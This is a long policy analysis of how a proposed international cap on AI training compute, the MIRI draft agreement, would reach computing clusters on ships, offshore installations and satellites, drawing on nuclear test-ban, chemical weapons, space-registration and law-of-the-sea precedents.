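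Both superpowers then moved their testing underground and continued for almost three decades. Developers might react to a training cap in the same way if it left them an affordable alternative. In 1963, states banned tests in the commons but still allowed them beneath their own territory. A cap that covered only national territory would do the reverse, although moving a computing cluster to sea or into orbit would cost more than moving a bomb test into a tunnel in Nevada did.

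Later agreements narrowed the exception. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting a numerical limit on an activity.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for starting with what parties can verify. Under a staged version of their own agreement, states would declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The clusters now at sea and in orbit are tiny, so a schedule based on size would reach them last. They warn that such a delay could give states more time to hide chips.

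### No inspectors, and two powers outside

The 1963 treaty has no inspection clause, no body to receive complaints and no procedure for answering them. Each party relies on its national technical means, which worked fairly well for tests in the atmosphere because their light, sound and fallout travel far. But few countries had the necessary sensors, and a government that detected a test could decide whether to tell anyone. A training run gives off no comparable signal, so a cap with no inspections would be much harder to enforce.

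France and the People's Republic of China never joined the treaty. The UK Parliament's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* lists "China" as a party, but this is the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and the People's Republic until 1980, but neither violated the treaty because it did not bind them.

The treaty was still useful without them, since each test that the superpowers moved underground produced less fallout. A cap might be much less useful with a major power outside it. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they think a promise not to help non-members would be too weak alone. Their draft also requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such development in non-member states.

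### The flash of September 1979

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two flashes because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. The flash could have come from anywhere in a 3,000-mile area that included the South Atlantic and the Indian Ocean (National Security Archive, 2006). A party to the 1963 treaty would have violated Article I if it had exploded a bomb there.

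*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reconstructs the American investigation from declassified files. In October 1979, a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, wrote that he would bet two to one that it came from a nuclear test.

The White House then appointed eight scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the technical evidence. Garwin served on this panel and changed his mind. In spring 1980, the panel concluded that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event" and suggested that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite.

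The panel had reasons for doubt. The satellite was more than two years past its design life, and the flash had some unusual features. Air Force flights found no fallout, seismic records were no help, and a report of fallout in New Zealand's rainwater was a false alarm.

The main evidence for a test was underwater sound. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced signals from that day to the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession in the southern Indian Ocean. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that only nuclear explosions at sea produced such signals. He called the White House panel's report a "whitewash".

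Burr and Cohen believe the satellite detected a nuclear test. *The Vela Incident*, a Space.com overview, reports that a 2017 study by Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer further supported this view. A test seems the likelier explanation, but the laboratory's report was still classified in 2016, so outsiders could not check the most important evidence.

Even proof of an explosion would not have identified who was responsible. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* (1979) assumed that a nuclear explosion had taken place and considered South Africa, Israel, India, Pakistan and the Soviet Union as suspects, as well as a joint test by South Africa and Israel. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary on the day of the flash that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". By February 1980, he was writing that his scientists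 increasingly believed Israel had done it.

The United States never officially named a culprit. Burr and Cohen point out that Carter had political reasons to avoid an answer. He had negotiated the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the flash, and a finding against Israel would have raised the question of sanctions.

An international body with a right to investigate could have questioned the suspects and published its evidence. The MIRI draft agreement would create such a body, but the United States or China could still use its veto to stop an inquiry for political reasons.

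A computing cluster at sea would be easier to trace than a bomb in one respect, because its hardware would remain after the violation. The draft also requires states to register the serial numbers of chips in covered clusters where these are available, so investigators who seized a vessel might be able to trace its chips to their source. But they would first need a reason to look for the vessel, and a cluster would not produce a flash to alert them as a nuclear explosion would.

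### Binding citizens abroad

Two later treaties require governments to control what their citizens do in other countries and in the commons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) lists it as open for signature since September 24, 1996, but not in force. Several states, including the United States and China, must still ratify it before it can take effect.

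Article VII of the CWC, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and Article III of the test ban, quoted in the CTBTO's *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2026), set out nearly the same three duties:

1. A party must prohibit people and companies from carrying out the banned activity on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction. Their nationality makes no difference. FAS's *Article III*, a commentary on the test ban, gives ships and aircraft flying the party's flag as examples of such places.
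2. It must do the same in places under its control, even if it has no jurisdiction there.
3. It must prohibit its own citizens from carrying out the activity anywhere in the world.

The CWC requires criminal penalties. Under the test ban, a party may choose criminal, civil or administrative ones.

The third duty covers only human beings, so, as FAS points out, the test ban does not require a state to extend its prohibition to companies operating abroad. But citizens who work for such a company are still bound, and the CTBTO, the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force, recommends that national laws also make companies and ultimately their directors liable. Some states define their citizens broadly. Kiribati's law implementing the CWC, published by PacLII, for example, includes anyone of Kiribati descent.

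A state can prohibit its citizens from doing something abroad more easily than it can stop them. FAS expects governments to act against offenders once they return to national territory. Both treaties require parties to give each other legal assistance, but an offender could stay in a country that has not joined the treaty. With AI, even a successful prosecution might come too late, because others could already have copied the finished model.

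According to FAS, a state does not breach its duty to prevent a nuclear explosion until one takes place. By the same logic, a training run would break a cap only when its total computation passed the limit, which could be near the end of the run. The CTBTO suggests making preparations and attempts illegal so that police can intervene earlier. The MIRI draft partly solves this problem by requiring advance approval.

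### Which clusters each wording would catch

The MIRI draft agreement has no separate clause on citizens abroad. Its training ban depends on whether a party has jurisdiction over the developer, and its hardware rule depends on whether a party has jurisdiction over the cluster.

The table shows how these rules and the older treaties would apply to a ship on the high seas that is training a model above the cap. It assumes that negotiators kept the older treaties' wording but replaced the weapons activities with training. The results are inferences from the texts.

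| Who runs the cluster, and the ship's flag | 1963 treaty | CWC and Comprehensive Test Ban | MIRI training ban | MIRI hardware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's company, party's flag | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A non-party's company, party's flag | Caught | Caught | Probably caught | Caught |
| A party's citizens, non-party's flag | Caught only if a party's government takes part | Citizens caught | Unclear | Probably not caught |
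| A party's company, non-party's flag | Caught only if a party's government takes part | Only citizens involved are caught | Probably caught | Probably not caught |
| A non-party's citizens, non-party's flag | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

The third case shows what a nationality clause adds. Suppose several Americans own 1,000 H100s on a ship registered in a country outside the agreement. If the agreement used the CWC's wording, the United States would have to make their training run illegal and could prosecute them when they came home. The clause would not give the United States authority over the ship, so the chips could keep running.

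Under the MIRI draft, the result depends on whether Americans at sea are "within" American jurisdiction. International law lets a state regulate its citizens abroad, which supports a broad reading. A government that did not want to act could argue that the CWC's negotiators wrote a separate clause for citizens abroad, so "jurisdiction" alone does not include them. This argument is not decisive, because the CWC refers to places under a state's jurisdiction, while the draft refers to entities. Adding a nationality clause to the draft would settle the question.

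The draft's wording is stronger for companies, because the older nationality clauses don't cover them. An agreement could combine the two wordings to cover both citizens and companies. A company might still try to escape the ban by setting up a subsidiary in a non-party state, but any citizens of a party who worked there would remain bound.

The people who run an offshore cluster may also work from land. If an engineer in California remotely started a training run on a ship in the Pacific, the engineer would be carrying out the banned activity partly on American territory. The first duty in the CWC and the test ban could therefore apply even if the ship, chips and owner were all foreign.

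Scher and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the commentary on their research rules, in which a company in one country has an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. Article VIII would forbid all three states from helping with prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or providing chips. But a large training run that uses familiar methods may not count as research, and the draft's ban on training doesn't list prohibited forms of help. Negotiators could add such a list, which would also cover a party that paid for a training run on someone else's ship.

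None of these clauses would cover a cluster on a ship flying a non-party's flag if that country's citizens operate it from home. For that case, the draft relies on its chip controls and Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could also stop non-parties from remotely renting the parties' AI chips, which would put pressure on the country but would not shut down an existing cluster.

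## State responsibility and registration of satellites

The MIRI draft agreement obliges a party to act against developers and clusters within its jurisdiction but does not define "jurisdiction". For satellites, Articles VI to VIII of the Outer Space Treaty supply much of the missing definition by tying a private satellite to one or more governments.

### How the treaty ties a satellite to a state

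Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for "national activities in outer space" even when a private company carries them out (United Nations, 2002). States are not normally responsible in this way for what companies do on land. "The appropriate State Party" must also authorize the company's activities and supervise them for as long as they continue.

The treaty does not specify which state is the appropriate one. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, a post on a technology industry blog, reports that this is usually taken to be the state where the operator is incorporated.

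Article VII makes launching states liable for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that under a later convention these states must pay for harm on the ground or to aircraft regardless of fault, but must pay for harm to other satellites only if they were at fault.

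Liability would do little to enforce a training cap, because a banned training run does not damage anything by itself. If a model trained in orbit later caused harm on Earth, the injured state would have to argue that the satellite had caused it, even though the satellite had only transmitted a file. Compensation would also come too late for the catastrophe that MIRI fears.

Article VIII lets the state of registry keep "jurisdiction and control" over a space object and anyone on board. Under the MIRI draft's hardware rule, the United States would have to declare a covered chip cluster on an American-registered satellite, because the cluster would be within American jurisdiction.

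None of these articles limits computing. Article VI requires states to make companies comply with the Outer Space Treaty, which doesn't mention computing. But Article III requires parties to follow international law in space, so a state that joined a treaty capping AI computing and let a company exceed the cap in orbit would arguably violate both treaties. This is an inference, and it applies only to states that have joined the computing treaty.

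### What a state has to report

The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* opened for signature in 1975. It requires a launching state to enter each object in a national register and to send the UN five kinds of information: the launching states, the object's number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit, and the "general function". The state must send this information "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. It need not report who owns the object, what equipment is on board or whether its use has changed since launch.

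States can report a satellite's "general function" in very broad terms, as an American filing shows. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) reproduces the US report on launches in May and June 2025, which describes each object's function with one of five letters. C covers practical uses of space technology "such as weather or communications", and all the SpaceX Starlink and Amazon Kuiper satellites are marked C. An orbital data center would presumably be marked C too, whether it answered queries or trained models.

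The filing was also slow. The first satellites it covered were launched on May 2, the UN entered them in its register on October 3, and the document came out on December 23, 235 days after that launch. A Starmind satellite could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 167 days or less, so it could have finished a banned run before the document appeared. People would almost certainly have known about the launch, but the public record would not have described the chips.

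The United States took much longer, almost three years, to report three other satellites in the same filing. They were launched in November 2022, carry the "USA" names that the American government gives its military satellites, and also have a C.

### How many satellites are missing

UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025), a presentation by the UN office that keeps the register, counts about 21,750 functional objects launched since the space age began. States had registered about 19,928 of them, leaving roughly 1,800, or 8 percent, unregistered. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a web page last updated less than two months earlier, puts the unregistered share at about 12 percent. The two sources use different descriptions of the objects they count, which may explain some of the gap.

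Part of the gap is delay, since the UN was still processing about 20 submissions when it updated the page. An older count, in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, allowed more time for late filings. It found that 469 of the 7,575 satellites and other payloads launched by the end of 2016, or 6.2 percent, were still unregistered a year later.

Few of these omissions look like attempts to hide something. McDowell, an astronomer who has compiled the UN's records since the 1990s, attributes most of them to administrative oversight or confusion about which state should register. *Unregistered Satellites*, a table of reasons for the omissions, classes 20 of the 469 cases as probably deliberate, including two Soviet space weapons tests in 1966. But a state that wanted to hide a banned computing cluster would also deliberately leave it unregistered.

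The planned constellations would also greatly increase the number of satellites to register. UNOOSA (2026) reported a record 2,636 registrations in 2025. If SpaceX launched all one million Starmind satellites between 2028 and 2040, the United States would have to register more than 80,000 a year. It could automate this, since each satellite takes up one line of a table, but a line with a letter C would not show which satellites needed checking.

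### One data center and four states

A single satellite can involve many countries. An American official at an event hosted by the FCC spoke of an object with "10 multinational touches", according to Payload, a space news outlet. An example with four countries is enough to show where a cap on AI computing could be difficult to apply.

Suppose a Japanese company builds an orbital data center with 70 H100-equivalents, and an Indian government rocket launches it from India for its owner, a company in Luxembourg. Two years later, the owner sells it, while it is in orbit, to a company in the United Arab Emirates. If all four states had joined a cap, each could be asked to apply it at a different stage.

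| Stage | State | Tie under space law | How it could apply the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Japan | None from construction alone | Inspect the factory, count the chips, block the export |
| Launch | India | Launching state, liable for damage | Inspect the satellite or refuse to launch it |
| Operation | Luxembourg | Responsible for its company, and normally the state of registry | License and supervise the company, and order it to stop a run |
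| After the sale | United Arab Emirates | Responsible for the new owner's activities | License and supervise the new owner |

Japan has the best chance to count the chips, but space law gives it no special duty to do so. A cap on AI computing would have to create that duty, as the MIRI draft does by tracking chips from the factory.

Luxembourg's position is open to dispute. A launching state includes "a State which launches or procures the launching", but here a company, not the government, bought the launch. If that purchase does not count as procurement by Luxembourg, India is the only launching state. Since the convention allows only launching states to register an object, India would then have jurisdiction over a computer that it had merely carried into orbit.

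Governments have already used similar arguments. *Complications*, which accompanies McDowell's survey, reports that the United Kingdom denied being the launching state or the state of registry for satellites of Inmarsat, an operator it hosted. The Netherlands likewise refused to be the state of registry for satellites owned by the Dutch company New Skies. Neither government said explicitly who should register the satellites instead, although they seemed to mean the state that carried out the launch. *Lost in Space?* points out that two New Skies satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, were still missing from the UN register after more than 15 years in operation.

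An unregistered data center would be a problem for the MIRI draft's hardware rule, because no state would have jurisdiction over it under Article VIII. The draft's training ban would be less affected, since it depends on jurisdiction over the developer.

The United States takes a more practical approach, writing in its 2025 filing that it is "not necessarily a launching State" of the objects it registers. This departs from the Registration Convention's wording, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a party has jurisdiction over an object if the object is on its register. For a cap on computing in orbit, one government that accepts jurisdiction too readily is better than two that each say the other is responsible.

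### When the satellite changes hands in orbit

The sale to the Emirati company is harder to handle because the United Arab Emirates took no part in the launch and so, under the convention's wording, cannot become the state of registry. Luxembourg would keep jurisdiction over a satellite controlled from Abu Dhabi. India would remain liable for any damage, because the sale does not change its role in the launch.

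The convention lets launching states agree among themselves on jurisdiction and control, but does not mention agreements with a later buyer. UNOOSA lists transfers of ownership in orbit among the issues that registration practice still has to adapt to.

States have transferred satellite registrations before. Sweden bought the British satellite Marcopolo 1 in orbit, and the registration moved from the United Kingdom to Sweden in 1999. British registrations of Hong Kong satellites also passed to China after the 1997 handover, without a sale. The Swedish case is the better precedent for a data center. It shows that two governments can move a registration when both agree, but it doesn't show what happens when they disagree.

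Such a disagreement would be likely if Luxembourg had joined the cap and the United Arab Emirates had not. Luxembourg could forbid the sale, and the MIRI draft would presumptively require it to, since the draft's limits on transfers apply even if the chips do not physically move. If the company sold the satellite anyway, Luxembourg could fine the company and would still have legal jurisdiction over the chips, but it could not switch them off without the new owner's access codes. A party could reduce this risk by granting the original license only if the operator gives the government a means of shutting the satellite down.

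A company can also avoid a sale by renting out the chips. If a developer in a fifth country trained a model on the satellite, Article VI would not clearly make that country responsible, because using a rented computer in orbit may not count as a national activity in space. Luxembourg would still have to supervise the satellite's operator, so a cap would work better if it required operators to find out what their customers were running.

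### Flags of convenience

Shipowners often register their vessels in countries with light rules, a practice known as sailing under a flag of convenience. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that satellite operators may do the same and wants Congress to prevent it. The risk is plausible because, under the usual reading of Article VI, a company can choose which country supervises it by setting up a subsidiary there.

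The Swarm case shows how an operator can get around its own regulator. Swarm Technologies, an American startup, asked the FCC for permission to operate four communications satellites about 10 centimeters across. The FCC refused in December 2017 because it thought they were too small to track reliably. An Indian rocket launched them the following month anyway. Swarm later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty, but by then the satellites had been in orbit for almost a year.

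Swarm was still subject to American law and had not moved to a country with lighter rules. The failure was that the launch went ahead without the American government's approval. Members of a cap could prevent this by refusing to launch any satellite with a covered chip cluster until the operator's state confirmed its approval.

Foley Hoag notes that one satellite may have several launching states, which limits what an operator can gain by registering it in a permissive country. A ship has only one flag state at a time, and its owner can switch to another. A satellite operator that set up a subsidiary in a permissive country would still need a rocket and a launch site, and the state providing them would be permanently liable for the satellite. As long as cheap launches depend on SpaceX, that state would usually be the United States.

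However, liability gives a state a reason to care about a satellite but no authority over it. Under Article VIII, only the state of registry has jurisdiction and control, so the other launching states have an interest in asking questions before launch but no authority to stop a training run afterward. Their interest is also in collisions and falling debris, not in what the chips compute. The fear of flags of convenience is therefore reasonable once a satellite is in orbit but much less so before launch.

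Ownership can be even harder to trace than registration. LaRivee and Petit (2026) report in *In space, everyone can hear you stream* that Gulf state investors bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of shares in SpaceX's $85 billion public offering, but acknowledge that such stakes do not amount to explicit control. Ownership matters less for a cap on computing than for data policy, because neither Article VI nor Article VIII depends on who a company's shareholders are.

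### Whether orbital computing is in a legal vacuum

In the JURIST commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma, an advocate for AI governance, calls orbital data centers "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond any democratic audit or subpoena. He argues that an American satellite holding Indian or European data would fall under several countries' laws at once, and that no court on the ground could seize it. He also mistakenly claims that Article VI assigns supervision to the launching state. The article assigns it to the "appropriate" state, which may be a different one.

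Foley Hoag takes nearly the opposite view, describing satellite law as relatively well established after more than 60 years. It points out that the American CLOUD Act lets investigators demand data from a provider under American jurisdiction even if the data is stored outside the United States, which would likely include orbit. The provider has staff, offices and bank accounts on the ground, so a court can put pressure on it without needing access to the satellite.

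Vale takes a view between the two and calls the legal position a grey zone. Article VIII mentions objects and personnel but not data, so some companies and experts want regulators to consider a "digital flag state" for data in orbit. LaRivee and Petit similarly say that governments are responsible for the satellites they launch, but that no framework settles who owns the data or where it may go.

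These objections are stronger for privacy law than for a training cap. A regulator protecting personal data has to know whose data it is and which country's rules apply to it in orbit. A cap requires authority over the developer and the chips, which Articles VI and VIII largely provide. Even Sharma accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction and control over the hardware of a SpaceX satellite.

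National law has a gap, however. American licenses cover launches, radio frequencies and remote sensing, but the Disruptive Competition Project finds no specific American rules for newer activities such as orbital data centers. Rules for an activity on the ground are generally assumed to apply in space too, although many are impractical there. The FCC could approve a million data center satellites, and no one would be responsible for checking what they compute. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision also makes it harder for agencies to fill such gaps without clear instructions from Congress, so an American promise to enforce a cap in orbit would probably need a new law.

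The legal comparison with ships supports Foley Hoag's side. Hobe, a specialist in space law, explains that registration extends the home state's law to ships, aircraft and space objects when they leave its territory. A satellite has further legal ties to states, because its launching states cannot withdraw from their liability and another state must answer for the operator's conduct. In practice, a ship is easier to control than an orbital data center, which never has to return, because a ship eventually needs a port, where officials can board it.

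Treaty drafters can also forget satellites. Vale notes that the jurisdiction rules in the new UN Convention against Cybercrime cover ships and aircraft but not satellites. If a cap on AI computing copied those rules, states would be left to argue about jurisdiction in orbit. Adding a few words to cover satellites could prevent this.

### What registration cannot do

Registration does not give other states a right to inspect a satellite or demand records of its computing. The nearest equivalent in the Registration Convention is a duty to help other states identify an object that has caused damage or may be "of a hazardous or deleterious nature". If a government worried about an orbital cluster could not identify it from the register, it could invoke this clause and ask states with tracking stations for help, but the procedure would end once the government knew whose it was.

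States that join a cap on AI computing could make the UN register more useful without amending the Registration Convention. The convention lets each state decide what its national register contains and send the UN additional information. The members could agree to report the number and type of AI chips on each satellite, the speed of its data links and any change of owner. Inspectors could check the chip count before launch, but that inspection would not let them verify later reports about how the operator was using the chips.

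None of this would bind a state outside the cap to its limit. If one of the state's companies launched a cluster from the state's own territory and trained a model above the limit, the state could register the satellite on time, describe its function accurately and supervise the company closely. It would then have met all its obligations under Articles VI to VIII, and the training run would be legal.

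## Who has jurisdiction over a data center at sea

A satellite's launching states never change, but the state responsible for a data center at sea depends on how far it is from shore and whether it counts as a ship. These rules come from the United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982), which has 172 parties by the United Nations' count. China is a party. The United States is not, but it accepts most of the rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The convention does not mention computing, so applying it to AI chips is an inference.

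A cluster that draws 50 MW would hold 25,000 to 33,000 H100s, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, and would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI draft agreement in 8 to 11 hours. Its owner could put the cluster 5, 100, 250 or 1,000 nautical miles from the coast.

### 5 miles: the territorial sea

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a coastal state claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, normally measured from the low-water line. Under Article 2, the state is sovereign over the water, seabed and airspace in that zone. A computing cluster 5 miles offshore is therefore subject to the state's law much as a cluster on land would be, whether it floats, hangs from a mooring or stands on the seabed. A cap on AI training that bound the coastal state would apply to the cluster.

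Foreign ships may cross a state's territorial sea without permission, a right called innocent passage. They must keep moving, and they lose the right if they do something that has no direct bearing on the crossing. Training an AI model has no direct bearing on it, so the coastal state could probably order a ship to leave if it ran its computing cluster while crossing.

### 100 miles: the exclusive economic zone

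A coastal state may have an exclusive economic zone from the edge of its territorial sea out to 200 nautical miles. *The Exclusive Economic Zone*, a study of how governments negotiated it, describes a compromise in which the coastal state's rights and other states' freedoms coexist. The coastal state has only the rights that the convention lists, not sovereignty. Under Article 58, other states keep the freedom to sail, fly and lay cables there.

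Article 60 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorize and regulate three kinds of structure:

- artificial islands, whatever their purpose;
- installations and structures for the purposes in Article 56, such as fishing, drilling and generating power, and for "other economic purposes";
- installations and structures that may interfere with the coastal state's rights in the zone.

If the cluster fits any of these categories, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over it, whatever the owner's nationality. The article also requires due notice of construction and a permanent warning of the structure's presence, so nobody could lawfully keep a fixed cluster secret.

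Whether the coastal state has jurisdiction over the cluster depends mostly on the words "other economic purposes". *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026), an engineering paper in favor of offshore data centers, calls coastal states' jurisdiction over computing equipment in the exclusive economic zone "legally untested in most jurisdictions". It also recommends offshore sites for AI training because, unlike work with regulated personal data, training need not stay in a particular country.

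A company that sells computing has an economic purpose in the ordinary sense, and the word "other" indicates that the drafters meant to go beyond the purposes in Article 56. The company could reply that Article 56 concerns economic exploitation of the zone itself, while a data center only occupies space there. That reply is weak for a cluster placed at sea to use the cold water. The broad reading is more convincing for any commercial cluster.

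The argument for coastal-state jurisdiction is less convincing for a cluster that a foreign government runs for its own navy, because the cluster sells nothing. States disagree about such installations. Brazil has declared that the coastal state controls every installation in its exclusive economic zone, whatever the purpose, while Italy has declared that it controls only the categories listed in Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

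Article 59 applies to rights that the convention gave to neither the coastal state nor other states. It calls for states to resolve a conflict "on the basis of equity", considering all the circumstances and how much the interests matter to the parties and to the international community as a whole. Neither side starts with an advantage. The wording allows a coastal state that had joined a training cap to argue that preventing a dangerous training run matters to everyone. But Article 59 is a standard for settling disputes and does not authorize the coastal state to shut the cluster down in the meantime. *Military Activities*, a chapter on the law of the zone, likewise treats military use as a right that the convention did not assign, so jurisdiction depends on the particular activity and its circumstances.

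A coastal state also has two means of control that do not depend on Article 60. The first concerns electricity, because Article 56 gives the state sovereign rights over producing energy "from the water, currents and winds". Chin and colleagues calculate that five 15 MW wind turbines could support 30 to 35 MW of computing, with batteries to cover short gaps, so a 50 MW cluster would need seven to nine. The owner could not lawfully build the turbines in the zone without the coastal state's consent.

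The second is the power cable, if the cluster draws electricity from shore. Article 79 lets every state lay cables across another's continental shelf, but the coastal state can set conditions on any cable that enters its territory or territorial sea. It could therefore refuse to connect the cluster until the owner accepted a limit on training.

### When a barge is a ship

Jurisdiction over a data center at sea can depend on whether it is a "ship" or an "installation", but the convention defines neither term. An installation with an economic purpose 100 miles from shore is under the coastal state's jurisdiction, while a ship there is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, where the owner has registered it.

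Some data centers at sea are easy to classify. *Offshore Data Centre* describes Highlander's Shanghai facility as having a transformer structure above the water and cylinders on the seabed below, so it is an installation. A container ship with servers in its hold counts as a ship while it sails.

A barge towed to a site and moored there for ten years is harder to classify. Its owner could argue that the hull is on a ship register, that it can leave, and that a ship at anchor is still a ship, as James Leonard argued about submarines in the seabed talks. The coastal state could reply that the barge no longer navigates and does the same job as a fixed platform. The coastal state has the better argument, because otherwise an owner could avoid Article 60 by giving a platform a hull.

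The trade magazine Offshore reports that Seatrium's floating data center design has approval in principle from Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships and offshore structures. Such certificates concern the engineering and do not settle who has jurisdiction.

Panthalassa's self-steering vessels look more like ships, but they fit poorly with Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires the flag state to ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers". Whether they count as ships would matter less inside an exclusive economic zone, because the coastal state controls the generation of the wave power they run on. On the high seas, it could determine whether any state is clearly responsible for them.

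Negotiators could avoid this argument by writing a cap that covers clusters on ships, installations and any other structure at sea. Each party could then apply the cap without first classifying the barge.

### 250 miles: high seas above, continental shelf below

Beyond 200 nautical miles, the water is high seas, but the seabed may be part of a coastal state's continental shelf. The shelf extends at least 200 miles, and farther where the landmass continues under water, with a limit of 350 miles in most cases. Article 77 gives the coastal state sovereign rights over the shelf's natural resources even if it has never claimed or used them.

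Article 80 applies the rules on installations to the continental shelf. If the shelf extended 250 miles out and the cluster's vessels stood on it there, the coastal state would have exclusive jurisdiction over them, subject to the same dispute about economic purposes. A ship directly above would be under its flag state's jurisdiction.

Jurisdiction over a floating platform is less certain. International Law Blog's *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* (2023) calls the limits on building on another state's shelf "a non-issue for floating islands". That is right for a platform that drifts. If the platform is anchored to the seabed, the coastal state could argue that it is "on the continental shelf", while the owner could cite Article 78, under which rights over the shelf do not change the legal status of the water above.

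Off many coasts the continental shelf ends before 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometers), and the coastal state would have no special rights over the cluster. It would probably have less practical influence too, because a cluster that far out might well make its own power. The distance is more than twice the 200 kilometers that Chin and colleagues take as the upper end for current and planned offshore installations.

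### 1,000 miles: the flag state

Article 87 gives all states the freedom to sail the high seas and to build artificial islands and other installations there, with due regard for other states' interests. Article 89 bars any state from claiming sovereignty over the water.

According to TechRadar's *The first AI nation*, a venture called Del Complex announced plans in 2023 for a ship with 10,000 H100s in international waters, and claimed that each such vessel would be a sovereign state under the convention. The convention offers no basis for this. Article 89 rules out sovereignty over the high seas, and Article 60 denies artificial islands and installations the status of islands, even close to shore. A vessel that relied on this claim and flew no recognized flag would be stateless.

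Every ship on the high seas should have a flag state. Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, that state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, except where treaties provide otherwise. Article 94 requires it to "effectively exercise" its jurisdiction and control. A party to the MIRI draft would therefore have to apply the draft's rules to a cluster on any ship it registers.

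An owner who avoided registration would lose more than it gained, because no state could object on behalf of a stateless ship and any country's warships may board one. States may also treat a ship that switches between two flags for convenience as stateless.

The people and companies behind the cluster also remain subject to their home governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct with substantial effects on its territory. A government might use this principle against a foreign training run that endangered its population, although such effects would be hard to prove before anyone had used the model. The review also cautions that a government can have a legal claim to jurisdiction over a data center without controlling it.

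Article 109 of the convention, on unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas, is one useful precedent for offshore activities that affect people on land. It was written with pirate radio stations in mind, and it allows prosecution by the flag state, the broadcaster's home state, any state where people can receive the broadcast, and any state whose authorized radio suffers interference. A cap could likewise give several states authority over the same offshore cluster, so that one permissive flag state could not protect it. Receiving a signal would be a poor test of jurisdiction over AI, however, because a training run need not send anything to the public.

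Article 109 also mentions the "State of registry of the installation", but the convention's articles on flags and registration cover only ships, and it does not require anyone to register an installation on the high seas. If the 50 MW cluster were an installation, the state that built or authorized it would probably have jurisdiction, though no article assigns jurisdiction. A cap could close this gap by requiring each party to register any offshore cluster that its citizens or companies own.

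### How open registries weaken control

Any state may grant its flag to a ship and then has primary jurisdiction over it on the high seas (Barnes, *Flag States*). Flags of convenience come from open registries, which accept foreign owners and compete for their fees. The largest open registries are those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. A 1986 United Nations convention on ship registration repeated the requirement but has never entered into force. In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in the *Saiga* case that other states cannot use the lack of a genuine link to challenge a registration. Under Article 94, a state with clear grounds to believe that a flag state is not exercising proper jurisdiction and control over a ship may report the facts to that flag state.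 The flag state must investigate, but it decides whether to act.

Ship registries in states outside the agreement are the obvious danger to a cap on AI computing, but registries in member states that cannot enforce it are also a danger. Lloyd (2021), a ship's captain, complains in *UNCLOS and Flag States*, an opinion piece about the treatment of crews, that some flag states have little maritime experience and no administration able to meet their legal duties. *Ship Registration*, a legal treatise, also finds that holding flag states responsible in practice "presents considerable difficulties". A government that struggles to supervise working conditions could hardly check how thousands of AI chips were being used.

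Owners can also change flags. Article 92 forbids this during a voyage or a port call, except after "a real transfer of ownership or change of registry". Under this exception, an owner could move a ship from a party's register to a non-party's while the cluster was at sea.

The major powers still have some influence. American companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, and an open registry whose ships could not use American or Chinese ports would soon lose customers. If the three largest registries joined, an owner would have to find a smaller, less reputable one. Parties could also treat a change to a non-party's flag as a transfer of chips, which the MIRI draft would presumptively forbid. But that would work only if the owner or the old flag state still controlled the hardware.

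### Peaceful purposes and military clusters

Article 88 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves the high seas "for peaceful purposes", and Article 58 extends this to the exclusive economic zone. Maritime powers have taken the phrase to permit naval patrols, exercises and other military activities that do not involve an unlawful threat or use of force. Article 95 supports this reading because it gives warships on the high seas complete immunity from every state except their own. The Antarctic Treaty is much stricter because it expressly forbids military measures.

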